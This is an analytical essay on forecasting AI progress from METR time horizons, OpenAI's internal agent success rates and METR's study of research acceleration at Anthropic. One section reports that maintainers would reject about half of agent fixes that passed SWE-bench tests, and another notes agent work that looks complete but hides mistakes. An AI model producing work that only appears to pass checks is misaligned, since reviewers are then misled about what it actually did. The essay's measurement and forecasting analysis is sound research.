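OpenAI has an AI agent classify the researchers' sessions by how long a person would probably need for the task and by whether the coding agent succeeded. The times are estimates, because OpenAI doesn't time people on these tasks. In September, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and its chart of monthly rates left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

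Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the sample more like a benchmark, because work that is hard to judge will drop out more often. It is easier to tell whether a training run started than whether a research proposal was good. Researchers also delegated little of this hard-to-judge work to agents. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, so the success rates hardly cover the choice of research directions.

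A task could also count as a success if the agent had help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI described its figures as covering tasks that agents complete on their own, and it had changed its method since September. A forecaster therefore shouldn't join the figures from the two reports into one series.

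The November report has its own series from March to October. Over those seven months, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary a lot with the type of work. Two of the figures below, for technical questions and for building environments, come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

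| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Success rates vary less between broad categories of work than between narrow ones, because averaging hides the kinds of work that agents do worst. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These differ by up to 26 percentage points, compared with 54 for the narrow categories.

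### Two growth rates from the same results

METR's logistic formula can turn OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. Take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The longer tasks are then exactly one doubling longer. In March, agents succeeded on the shorter tasks with odds of 0.30 to 1 and on the longer ones with odds of 0.15 to 1, so doubling the length halved the odds. Getting from 0.30 to even odds takes another 1.7 halvings of task length, which gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. The same calculation for both months and both thresholds gives:

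| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in log odds per doubling of length (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, the agents improved almost as fast as METR's latest trend, which doubles every 3.6 months. At 80%, they hardly improved. The difference comes entirely from β, because the two horizons are linked:

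h₈₀ = h₅₀ · 2^(−1.39/β)

The 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, since 80% success means odds of 4 to 1. With March's β, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with October's it is an eighth. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. The formula extends this pattern to tasks of a few minutes, where it predicts almost no improvement.

The 80% figures are unreliable, though. They come from extending a line through two points to tasks about ten times shorter than the ones measured. The lines for March and October cross at about eight minutes, so the fit implies that agents got worse at tasks shorter than that, which is hard to believe. Rounding alone could also explain the slow growth. OpenAI published whole percentages, and shifting each by up to half a point puts the 80% horizon between 9 and 17 minutes in March and between 13 and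 21 minutes in October. The horizon may have shrunk a little, or grown fast enough to double every six months. Rounding affects the 50% horizon much less, and its doubling time stays between four and just over six months.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives indirect evidence about shorter tasks. Using OpenAI's charts, he estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes after adjusting it upward to allow for unclear or unsolvable tasks and errors in the agents' tools. The unadjusted horizon must be lower, so agents seem to fail on short tasks somewhat more often than the line through the longer tasks predicts.

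METR's own suite has shown the same split between the 50% and 80% horizons. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes, and The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 mainly excels at longer tasks. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* found this puzzling because the two horizons had historically moved together. The split didn't last, as Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours and a 50% horizon of roughly 16, close to the fivefold ratio in METR's 2025 paper. The 50% figure is at the edge of what the suite can measure, so the true ratio may be larger, but one odd result for Opus 4.5 is still weak evidence of a lasting divergence.

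### Naam's case against the benchmark horizons

Naam compares the internal data with time horizons that forecasters infer from the ECI, all at 80% success:

| | 80% horizon on internal work | Benchmark-based estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

The estimates in the third column follow from Naam's ratios. The level gap is a little over five doublings at both companies. If internal work improves as fast as the benchmark, it trails the benchmark by about a year and a half. Naam also argues that there is a growth gap, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. At 3.6 months per doubling, it should have slightly more than doubled. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't confirm the slow growth.

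Differences in how the two sides measure human time may explain much of the level gap. METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers on METR's own code. Naam acknowledges that the difference could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a tenfold correction would reduce the ratios from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. The remaining gap would be roughly two doublings, or seven months.

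The correction applies if the classifier estimates how long a task would take an OpenAI engineer. If it estimates the time for a capable outsider, it is already using something like METR's scale, and the whole gap remains. OpenAI mentions only "the estimated time a human would take", which could mean either. OpenAI could easily check this by having some of its staff and some outside programmers do the same sample of tasks, then comparing their times with the classifier's estimates.

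The insiders' advantage can't easily explain slow growth, because a constant advantage doesn't change the slope. The advantage would have to increase from month to month to explain a growth gap.

### Why an 80% horizon can stall while a 50% horizon grows

No agent can complete an impossible request, and nobody can reliably complete one that is too vague. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite where it finds them, but researchers at work sometimes ask for things that can't be done. Suppose a share u of all requests is impossible at every length. The observed success rate is then

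p(t) = (1 − u) · s(t)

where s(t) is the success rate on the possible tasks. If u is 20%, an agent that never fails on a possible task just reaches 80% overall. An 80% horizon measured on all requests would then stay at zero however much the agents improved, while the 50% horizon could keep growing.

Dividing OpenAI's success rates by 1 − u and repeating the earlier calculation gives horizons for the possible tasks alone:

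| Impossible requests | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 to 133 minutes | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 to 181 minutes | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 72 to 248 minutes | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

If one request in ten is impossible, the 80% horizon grows twice as fast as it seems to, while the 50% horizon changes far less. OpenAI's results can't rule out either share, because agents failed 21% of the time even at monitoring training runs, their most successful type of work. Naam says his overall conclusions hardly change under different assumptions about such requests. His estimate of the level is probably fairly robust, since even the 44 minutes in the last row is far below nine hours, but the growth rate depends much more on the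 assumption.

A mixture of easy and hard kinds of work has a similar effect. Suppose half of all ten-minute requests are for monitoring and half are for serving code, and agents complete only 50% of the serving requests. Even if they completed every monitoring request, their average would be 75%, so the 80% horizon would stay below ten minutes until they got better at serving code. But the 50% horizon could keep growing through improvements in monitoring alone. This is a reason to pay attention to the 80% horizon when forecasting general ability, despite its problems, because it depends more on the kinds of work that AI does badly.

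Changes in what people delegate may also hide progress. OpenAI reports that researchers increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length accounts for the increase in length, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. By October, each researcher was also running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Two-thirds of them ran at least four agents at once at peak times. People who use agents that much will probably make requests they wouldn't have bothered with in May, and may describe each one less carefully.

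Naam's window from June to October falls almost entirely within this surge, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better agents from that of harder requests. OpenAI could separate them by saving a sample of requests from March, with the files as they were then, and giving the same sample to each new model. Until a company does this, the slow growth at 80% suggests that METR's growth rate may not carry over to research work, but it isn't a reliable estimate of a lower rate.

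### How useful is an agent that fails half the time?

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% horizons doesn't address reliability, and that METR has no curves for 95% or 99% success. Under the logistic formula with METR's average β of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of one working week has a 95% horizon of about 80 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. These figures are guesses, because at such high success rates a handful of faulty tasks would determine the result.

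The success rate that someone needs depends on how long it takes to check the work. If a researcher has a three-hour task and first gives it to an agent that succeeds 46% of the time, she saves 83 minutes of work on average. Delegating is worthwhile if describing the task and checking the answer take less time than that. At March's success rate of 23%, the limit would have been 41 minutes. So the same agents may be very useful to researchers who can run a quick test, but nearly useless in a job where checking takes as long as doing the work. A commenter on Marcus's post makes much the same distinction between research and software that goes straight to customers.

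The calculation also assumes that she notices every failure. In its review of OpenAI's report, TechRadar notes that work can look complete but contain mistakes that people need a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having help from a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. In another, with 101 respondents, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, so the 40% is not a measured productivity gain. But the answers make it implausible that a system with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can do only 16 minutes' worth of useful work.

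Research does not speed up in proportion to the help agents give. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck, with computing power as another limit. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most five times as fast.

### Code that passes its tests

Most programming benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, count a fix as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. On a real project, the maintainers also have to accept it. In March 2026, METR asked maintainers to review fixes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them into their projects, according to *Notes*, METR's page of short research updates.

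This level gap appears even within software, on tasks that a program can score. If maintainers rejected half of the passing fixes at every task length, an agent would have to pass the tests every time to get half of its work merged. Its 50% horizon could then be close to zero for mergeable code, even if it was hours long for code that passes tests.

The finding is a limited measure of what agents can do. METR warns that human feedback or more elicitation, meaning more effort to get good work out of a model, could make the agents more useful than they appear from the raw result. Human programmers also often have to revise their work after a review. The summary gives only one acceptance rate for recent agents, which shows that there is a gap but not whether it is shrinking.

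In a 2025 METR trial, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, a result also cited in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

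The trial shows that a horizon measured against newcomers can greatly overstate the help that experts get on their own projects. On METR's suite, the leading models of early 2025 had a 50% horizon of nearly an hour, so a forecaster might have expected them to save time on tasks of an hour or two. But the developers in the trial were insiders who could do many of their tasks quickly and knew about unwritten requirements. The result applies to those tools and those developers, and AI systems have changed a great deal since.

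Repeating the trial has become harder. In its February 2026 progress report, METR describes changing the design of its follow-up, partly because developers now run several agents in parallel. When someone works on one task while agents work on three others, the time spent on a single task no longer measures how much time AI saves. METR has been looking for alternatives. In one exploratory study, it used 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate an upper limit on the time saved.

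Surveys avoid the timing problem but depend on people's judgment of their own work. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and its *Featured Research* reports a median self-reported change in the value of their work of 1.4 to 2 times because of AI. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. In the trial, AI raised the time developers took to 119% of normal, but they believed it had cut their time to 80%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would turn the survey's 1.4 into slightly less than 1 and its 2 into about 1.3. This is only an illustration, because value isn't the same as speed and the people and tools were different.

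Counts of code, by contrast, are precise but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even on this favourable reading, useful work may have grown much less than the amount of code.

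### Research projects and freelance jobs

Whole projects are closer to what forecasts of general AI are about. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes tests its researchers call shadow evaluations. The researchers chose two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. They then gave AI agents the same questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and access to models. The essay reports that the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

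Two rejections were the likely outcome if METR's trend holds. The authors had spent months on their questions, and on METR's curve, even a system with a 50% horizon of a working week would have only a 10–18% chance of completing a three-month task. It would have a 67–81% chance of failing both times. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem.

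The agents' logs are more informative than the verdicts. The expert reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day, then stopped with more than half of their budget for model access unspent and hours left before the deadline. Their own automated reviews raised many of the problems the experts later pointed out, but the agents mostly added caveats to their results instead of changing course.

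These failures seem to come from poor judgment rather than a lack of time or technical skill. They resemble the failures on METR's judgment tasks, where no model designed an AI evaluation that METR's staff considered useful. Two case studies and a few judgment tasks can't show how common this weakness is, but both suggest the same one. It could remain even if models' time horizon on well-specified programming tasks grows.

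The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design, video, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced it in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. For a software task of that length, METR's curve gives GPT-5, the leading model on its chart that month, about a 20% success rate. The comparison mixes different agents and quite different tasks, but it suggests a level gap of nearly four doublings in time horizon.

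That first result is too old to describe current systems. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20% on the index, and perhaps under 10%. Even 10% would be four times the best score of October 2025. Later scores on the same projects, unlike a single low score, could show how fast AI systems are improving at producing acceptable freelance work.

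Interviews provide the only evidence of change over time in research judgment. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

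## How much weight should a forecaster give to such an extrapolation?

METR's curve is only one of several inputs to a forecast about research tasks, freelance jobs or any other work outside METR's suite. A forecaster who writes down the other inputs as ranges can see which of them her answer depends on. She could proceed like this:

1. Name the target tasks, the success rate and the date.
2. Project the benchmark to that date with several curves and several fitting windows.
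3. Subtract a level gap and allow for a growth gap, each with a range.
4. Ask whether whatever produced the trend will last that long.
5. Combine the result with other evidence.
6. Write down in advance what would change the forecast.

A forecast needs an exactly defined target because small changes in the definition can move the date by decades. In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the same definition moved the dates by 10 to 15 years. The required success rate also matters, because raising it makes the horizon much shorter.

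### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how long a task AI systems will complete half the time in a certain kind of office work, two years from now. All the inputs here are illustrative. The best system has a 16-hour horizon on the benchmark, where horizons double every four months. Its horizon on the office tasks is three to seven doublings shorter, and it grows either as fast as on the benchmark or half as fast. Let G be the level gap, B the benchmark's doubling time in months, and r the growth rate on the office tasks as a share of the benchmark's. The horizon on the office tasks after t months is then

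h(t) = 16 hours · 2^(r · t/B − G)

In 24 months the benchmark horizon doubles six times and reaches 1,024 hours, or about six working months. The office tasks lag far behind:

| Level gap | Target horizon today | After 24 months, growing as fast as the benchmark | After 24 months, growing half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 2 hours | 128 hours | 16 hours |
| 5 doublings | 30 minutes | 32 hours | 4 hours |
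| 7 doublings | 7.5 minutes | 8 hours | 1 hour |

The forecast ranges from one hour to 128 hours, a spread of seven doublings. Four of these come from the level gap and three from the growth gap. The doubling time matters much less, since shortening it from 4.3 months to 3.6 adds only about one doubling over the two years.

However, 3.6 and 4.3 months are both close to the doubling times estimated from recent models. METR's published doubling times range from 89 days to seven months, a difference of nearly five doublings in the benchmark horizon over two years. The transfer between tasks therefore matters more than the fit only if the forecaster has good reason to prefer the recent data. She should also try other curves, because an S-curve with a low ceiling would change the forecast more than any of these doubling times would.

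The level gap in this example is similar to those researchers have found. OpenAI's October results, converted to a 50% horizon, are about four doublings below the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's suite. The gap was nearly four doublings for freelance projects and five to seven for computer use.

A forecaster can infer little about the growth gap from a level gap measured once. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to 16 hours on the benchmark takes eight doublings. If performance on the office tasks was level with the benchmark in GPT-4's time and has improved half as fast since, it is now four doublings behind. It would also be four doublings behind if the gap had always been that large and both had improved at the same rate. In the first case, the gap grows by another three doublings over the next two years, while in the second it stays the same. To tell these cases apart, the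 forecaster needs results on the same office tasks from at least two dates.

### From a range to a weight

The extreme values in the table require both gaps to be at the ends of their ranges, so they are less likely than the values in between. The forecaster can give each input a probability distribution and add up the variances, measured in doublings:

| Input | Assumption | Share of the variance |
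|---|---|---|
| Level gap | 90% likely to be between 3 and 7 doublings | 58% |
| Growth on the target tasks | equally likely to be anywhere from half the benchmark's rate to all of it | 29% |
| Benchmark horizon today | 95% likely to be within a factor of two of 16 hours | 10% |
| Doubling time | 90% likely to be between 3.6 and 4.3 months | 2% |

If the inputs are independent, the central forecast is about 11 hours, with a 90% interval from roughly 2 to 70 hours. The chance that the horizon reaches a 40-hour working week is about one in eight. But a large level gap probably makes slow growth more likely, since slow growth may have caused it. A correlation of −0.5 between the level gap and the growth rate raises the chance of reaching a working week to about one in six, and also raises the chance of a very short horizon.

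The total variance also determines how much weight the extrapolation deserves. If two independent estimates have error variances σ₁² and σ₂², the average with the smallest expected squared error gives the first one a weight of

w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose people who know the office work well expect a horizon of three hours, with a standard error of two doublings. The extrapolation's standard error is 1.6 doublings, so it gets 61% of the weight, and the combined forecast is about seven hours. A forecaster who ignored the uncertainty in both gaps would put the extrapolation's standard error at 0.6 doublings and give it 92% of the weight.

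Other evidence is rarely independent of the curve, though. Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they regard this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. But many of the people who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets have seen METR's chart. If the errors of the extrapolation and the experts have a correlation of 0.5, adding the experts' opinion reduces the standard error from 1.6 to 1.5 doublings, compared with about 1.2 if the errors were independent.

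### What if computing power grows more slowly?

Time horizons have grown because developers used more computing power and data, found better algorithms and, more recently, had AI systems help with the research. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a paper co-written by one of its researchers, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, on how much the growth of AI capabilities would slow if computing power grew more slowly. In it, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker point out that developers need computing power both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. From their model of algorithmic progress and the roughly constant growth rates of time horizons and computing power since 2019, they derive that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of computing power. When they apply the model to OpenAI's projected computing power, an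 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

In the worked forecast, if the growth rate of computing power halved immediately, the benchmark's doubling time would lengthen to eight months, and the benchmark horizon would double three times in two years instead of six. If the growth rate halved after a year, the horizon would double four and a half times.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model rules out the important possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic research enough to make up for slower growth in computing power. METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on whether this has begun.

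### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Zvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores of unreleased models, computing power used for training, headcount, and the amount of code staff produced.

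METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which excluded the newest unreleased models that METR included.

Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, says the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

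The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a rival explanation. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Todd had considered a similar explanation for that year's jump in capabilities in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. Todd thought a larger model could bring future progress forward, but that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing model size at that rate.

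METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. This may be compatible with Ord's explanation, because a company whose total computing power grows steadily can still put an unusually large share of it into one model. It is hard to tell a jump from a steeper trend using the scores alone, since only a year of data follows the change. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the scores, which were the main part of what Anthropic allowed it to publish.

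### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez says hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but don't explain why it has lasted. The timing is fairly weak evidence for the AI explanation. Growth sped up around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours, but many other things changed at Anthropic in the same year.

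The staff's own estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster. For example, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the company works only twice as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with quite different ones. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

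Anthropic's redactions also limit how much weight a forecaster should give the study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A forecaster who trusts METR can move her estimate towards its conclusion but should keep a wide range.

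The difference between Ord's 1.4 and METR's 1.9 matters. If horizons doubled every four months before the acceleration and then sped up by the same factor as the index, they would double 8.4 times in two years using Ord's figure and 11.4 times using METR's. But a forecaster shouldn't adjust the latest doubling time by either factor, because the 3.6 months reported in November already includes some of the faster period. She should also hesitate to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry, since the estimate that included all developers' models was lower.

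If AI doubles the speed of research and the speedup stays at two, horizons still grow exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time. They grow faster than exponentially only if AI's contribution keeps increasing by enough to outweigh growing difficulty elsewhere. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in that assessment. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with only early signs of autonomous contributions. I consider the study good evidence for a shorter doubling time on well-specified tasks, but weak evidence for a particular curve beyond next year.

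### Should a forecaster damp the trend?

Researchers who study forecasting in business and economics often assume that a trend will weaken. In 1985, Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced a method that reduces the trend by a constant factor at each step:

forecast for τ steps ahead = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^τ) · b

Here b is the current growth per step, and φ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly that growth fades. With φ = 1, this is a straight-line extrapolation. For time horizons, the level is the logarithm of the horizon, and if each step is four months, b is one doubling.

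The choice of φ has a large effect on the worked forecast. Without damping, the benchmark horizon reaches 1,024 hours after six steps. With φ = 0.9 it doubles only 4.2 times and reaches about 300 hours, and with φ = 0.8 it doubles about three times and reaches 124 hours. Damping also creates a ceiling, because the sum in brackets can never exceed φ / (1 − φ). This limits the horizon to nine doublings in total for φ = 0.9, or about four working years, and to four doublings for φ = 0.8, or a month and a half of working time.

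The case for damping is mostly empirical. In the M3 competition, which compared forecasting methods on 3,003 series from business, economics and other fields, damped trends were more accurate on average than undamped ones. A short series often makes a temporary burst of growth look permanent, and damping limits the error when the burst ends. Growth in computing power will probably slow, which is another reason to damp AI trends.

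One argument against damping is that most of the series in those competitions were sales, prices and similar figures, whereas the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied showed no clear tendency to fall short of their trends for the first 11 years. METR's original seven-month trend was far too low for 2026, and damping it would have made the forecast worse. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, damping will again push forecasts in the wrong direction.

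A compromise is to damp the recent growth rate towards the long-run rate instead of towards zero. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* drew such a path, with the doubling time returning from about 3.5 months to seven by the end of 2026. A more gradual version might start with a doubling time of four months and lose half of the growth above the long-run rate each year. The benchmark horizon would then double 4.8 times in two years instead of six. This curve seems sensible to include alongside an undamped exponential and a faster one. Using it alone would require confidence that the recent acceleration is temporary, which METR's study makes harder to justify.

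### Which inputs do forecasters disagree about?

The AI Futures Project used two methods in its original forecast for *AI 2027*. In one, it extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length an AI would need to replace the best programmers at an AI company. In the other, it estimated when AI systems would saturate RE-Bench and added time to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without quick feedback. The group has since also considered AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up programmers.

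Forecasters can allow for a level gap by requiring a longer horizon on the benchmark. For example, a forecaster who thinks programming at an AI company requires a horizon of 125 hours can set the threshold at 1,000 hours on the benchmark, which is three doublings higher. The criticism from titotal was mainly about the shape of the group's curve. Naam's criticism is about the level gap and the growth gap, so fitting a better curve to METR's suite wouldn't resolve it.

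Revenue and coding uplift are useful because they don't depend on a benchmark's choice of tasks. Revenue, which Todd calls a favourite "benchmark", presumably reflects AI's usefulness to customers, even for work that nobody can score automatically. But revenue also changes with prices and public awareness, and a shortage of computing power can limit it. Measures of uplift still depend on the questions and tasks that researchers choose, as METR's experience with surveys shows.

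Epoch AI fits several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to each of its capability measures and compares how well they predict results left out of the fit. This gives forecasters a less arbitrary way to choose a curve, but they can't use it to estimate the gaps, because the results left out come from the same kinds of task as the ones in the fit.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and also asks superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Panelists can consider regulation, costs and slow adoption, which METR's curve leaves out. But a reader who sees only a median date can't tell whether the panel expects benchmark progress to slow, expects large gaps between performance on the benchmark and on the target tasks, or has a very demanding definition of AGI. Asking the panel to forecast the benchmark and the target tasks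 separately would reveal more of the disagreement.

Sceptics also differ in which of the optimists' inputs they dispute. Marcus's reliability objection concerns the success rate. Someone who needs 95% success instead of 50% has to subtract about five doublings at METR's average slope, which is as large as the middle level gap in the worked forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise open-ended work and the time organisations need to adopt new tools. Their point about open-ended work concerns the gaps. Adoption time matters to what the forecast is for, because an AI system may be able to do a job for years before companies reorganise their work around it.

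At the other extreme, Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt considers METR's findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. These forecasts depend heavily on AI's contribution to research continuing to grow and on the resulting progress spreading beyond well-specified tasks. METR's study gives some support to the first assumption but much less to the second. (The index may miss progress as well as exaggerate it. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that mathematics scores haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.)

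### Results that should change the forecast

The forecaster should choose these results in advance, because otherwise she can explain away almost any outcome by adjusting one of the gaps. In the worked forecast with a level gap of five doublings, the horizon on the office tasks is 30 minutes today. After a year it should be four hours if those tasks improve as fast as the benchmark, and about 85 minutes if they improve half as fast. Testing new systems on the same tasks would help tell these two cases apart, although the usual margin of error would leave some overlap. If the benchmark horizon fell well short of the expected 128 hours by then, she should change the curve instead of the gaps.

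Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems either complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. The first could happen simply because METR's trend continues, without any change in the gap between AI's performance at programming and at other work. The second would be much stronger evidence for a forecast of general AI, but it is harder to define, and measuring it depends on companies sharing data.

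Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell when a precise trigger has been reached. The company's threshold was AI speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it analysed the private numbers. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the index alone couldn't show whether the true figure was above or below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold, and Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed it. A forecaster who wants to act in time could set a lower trigger, or act once the probability of having crossed the threshold passes a level chosen in advance.
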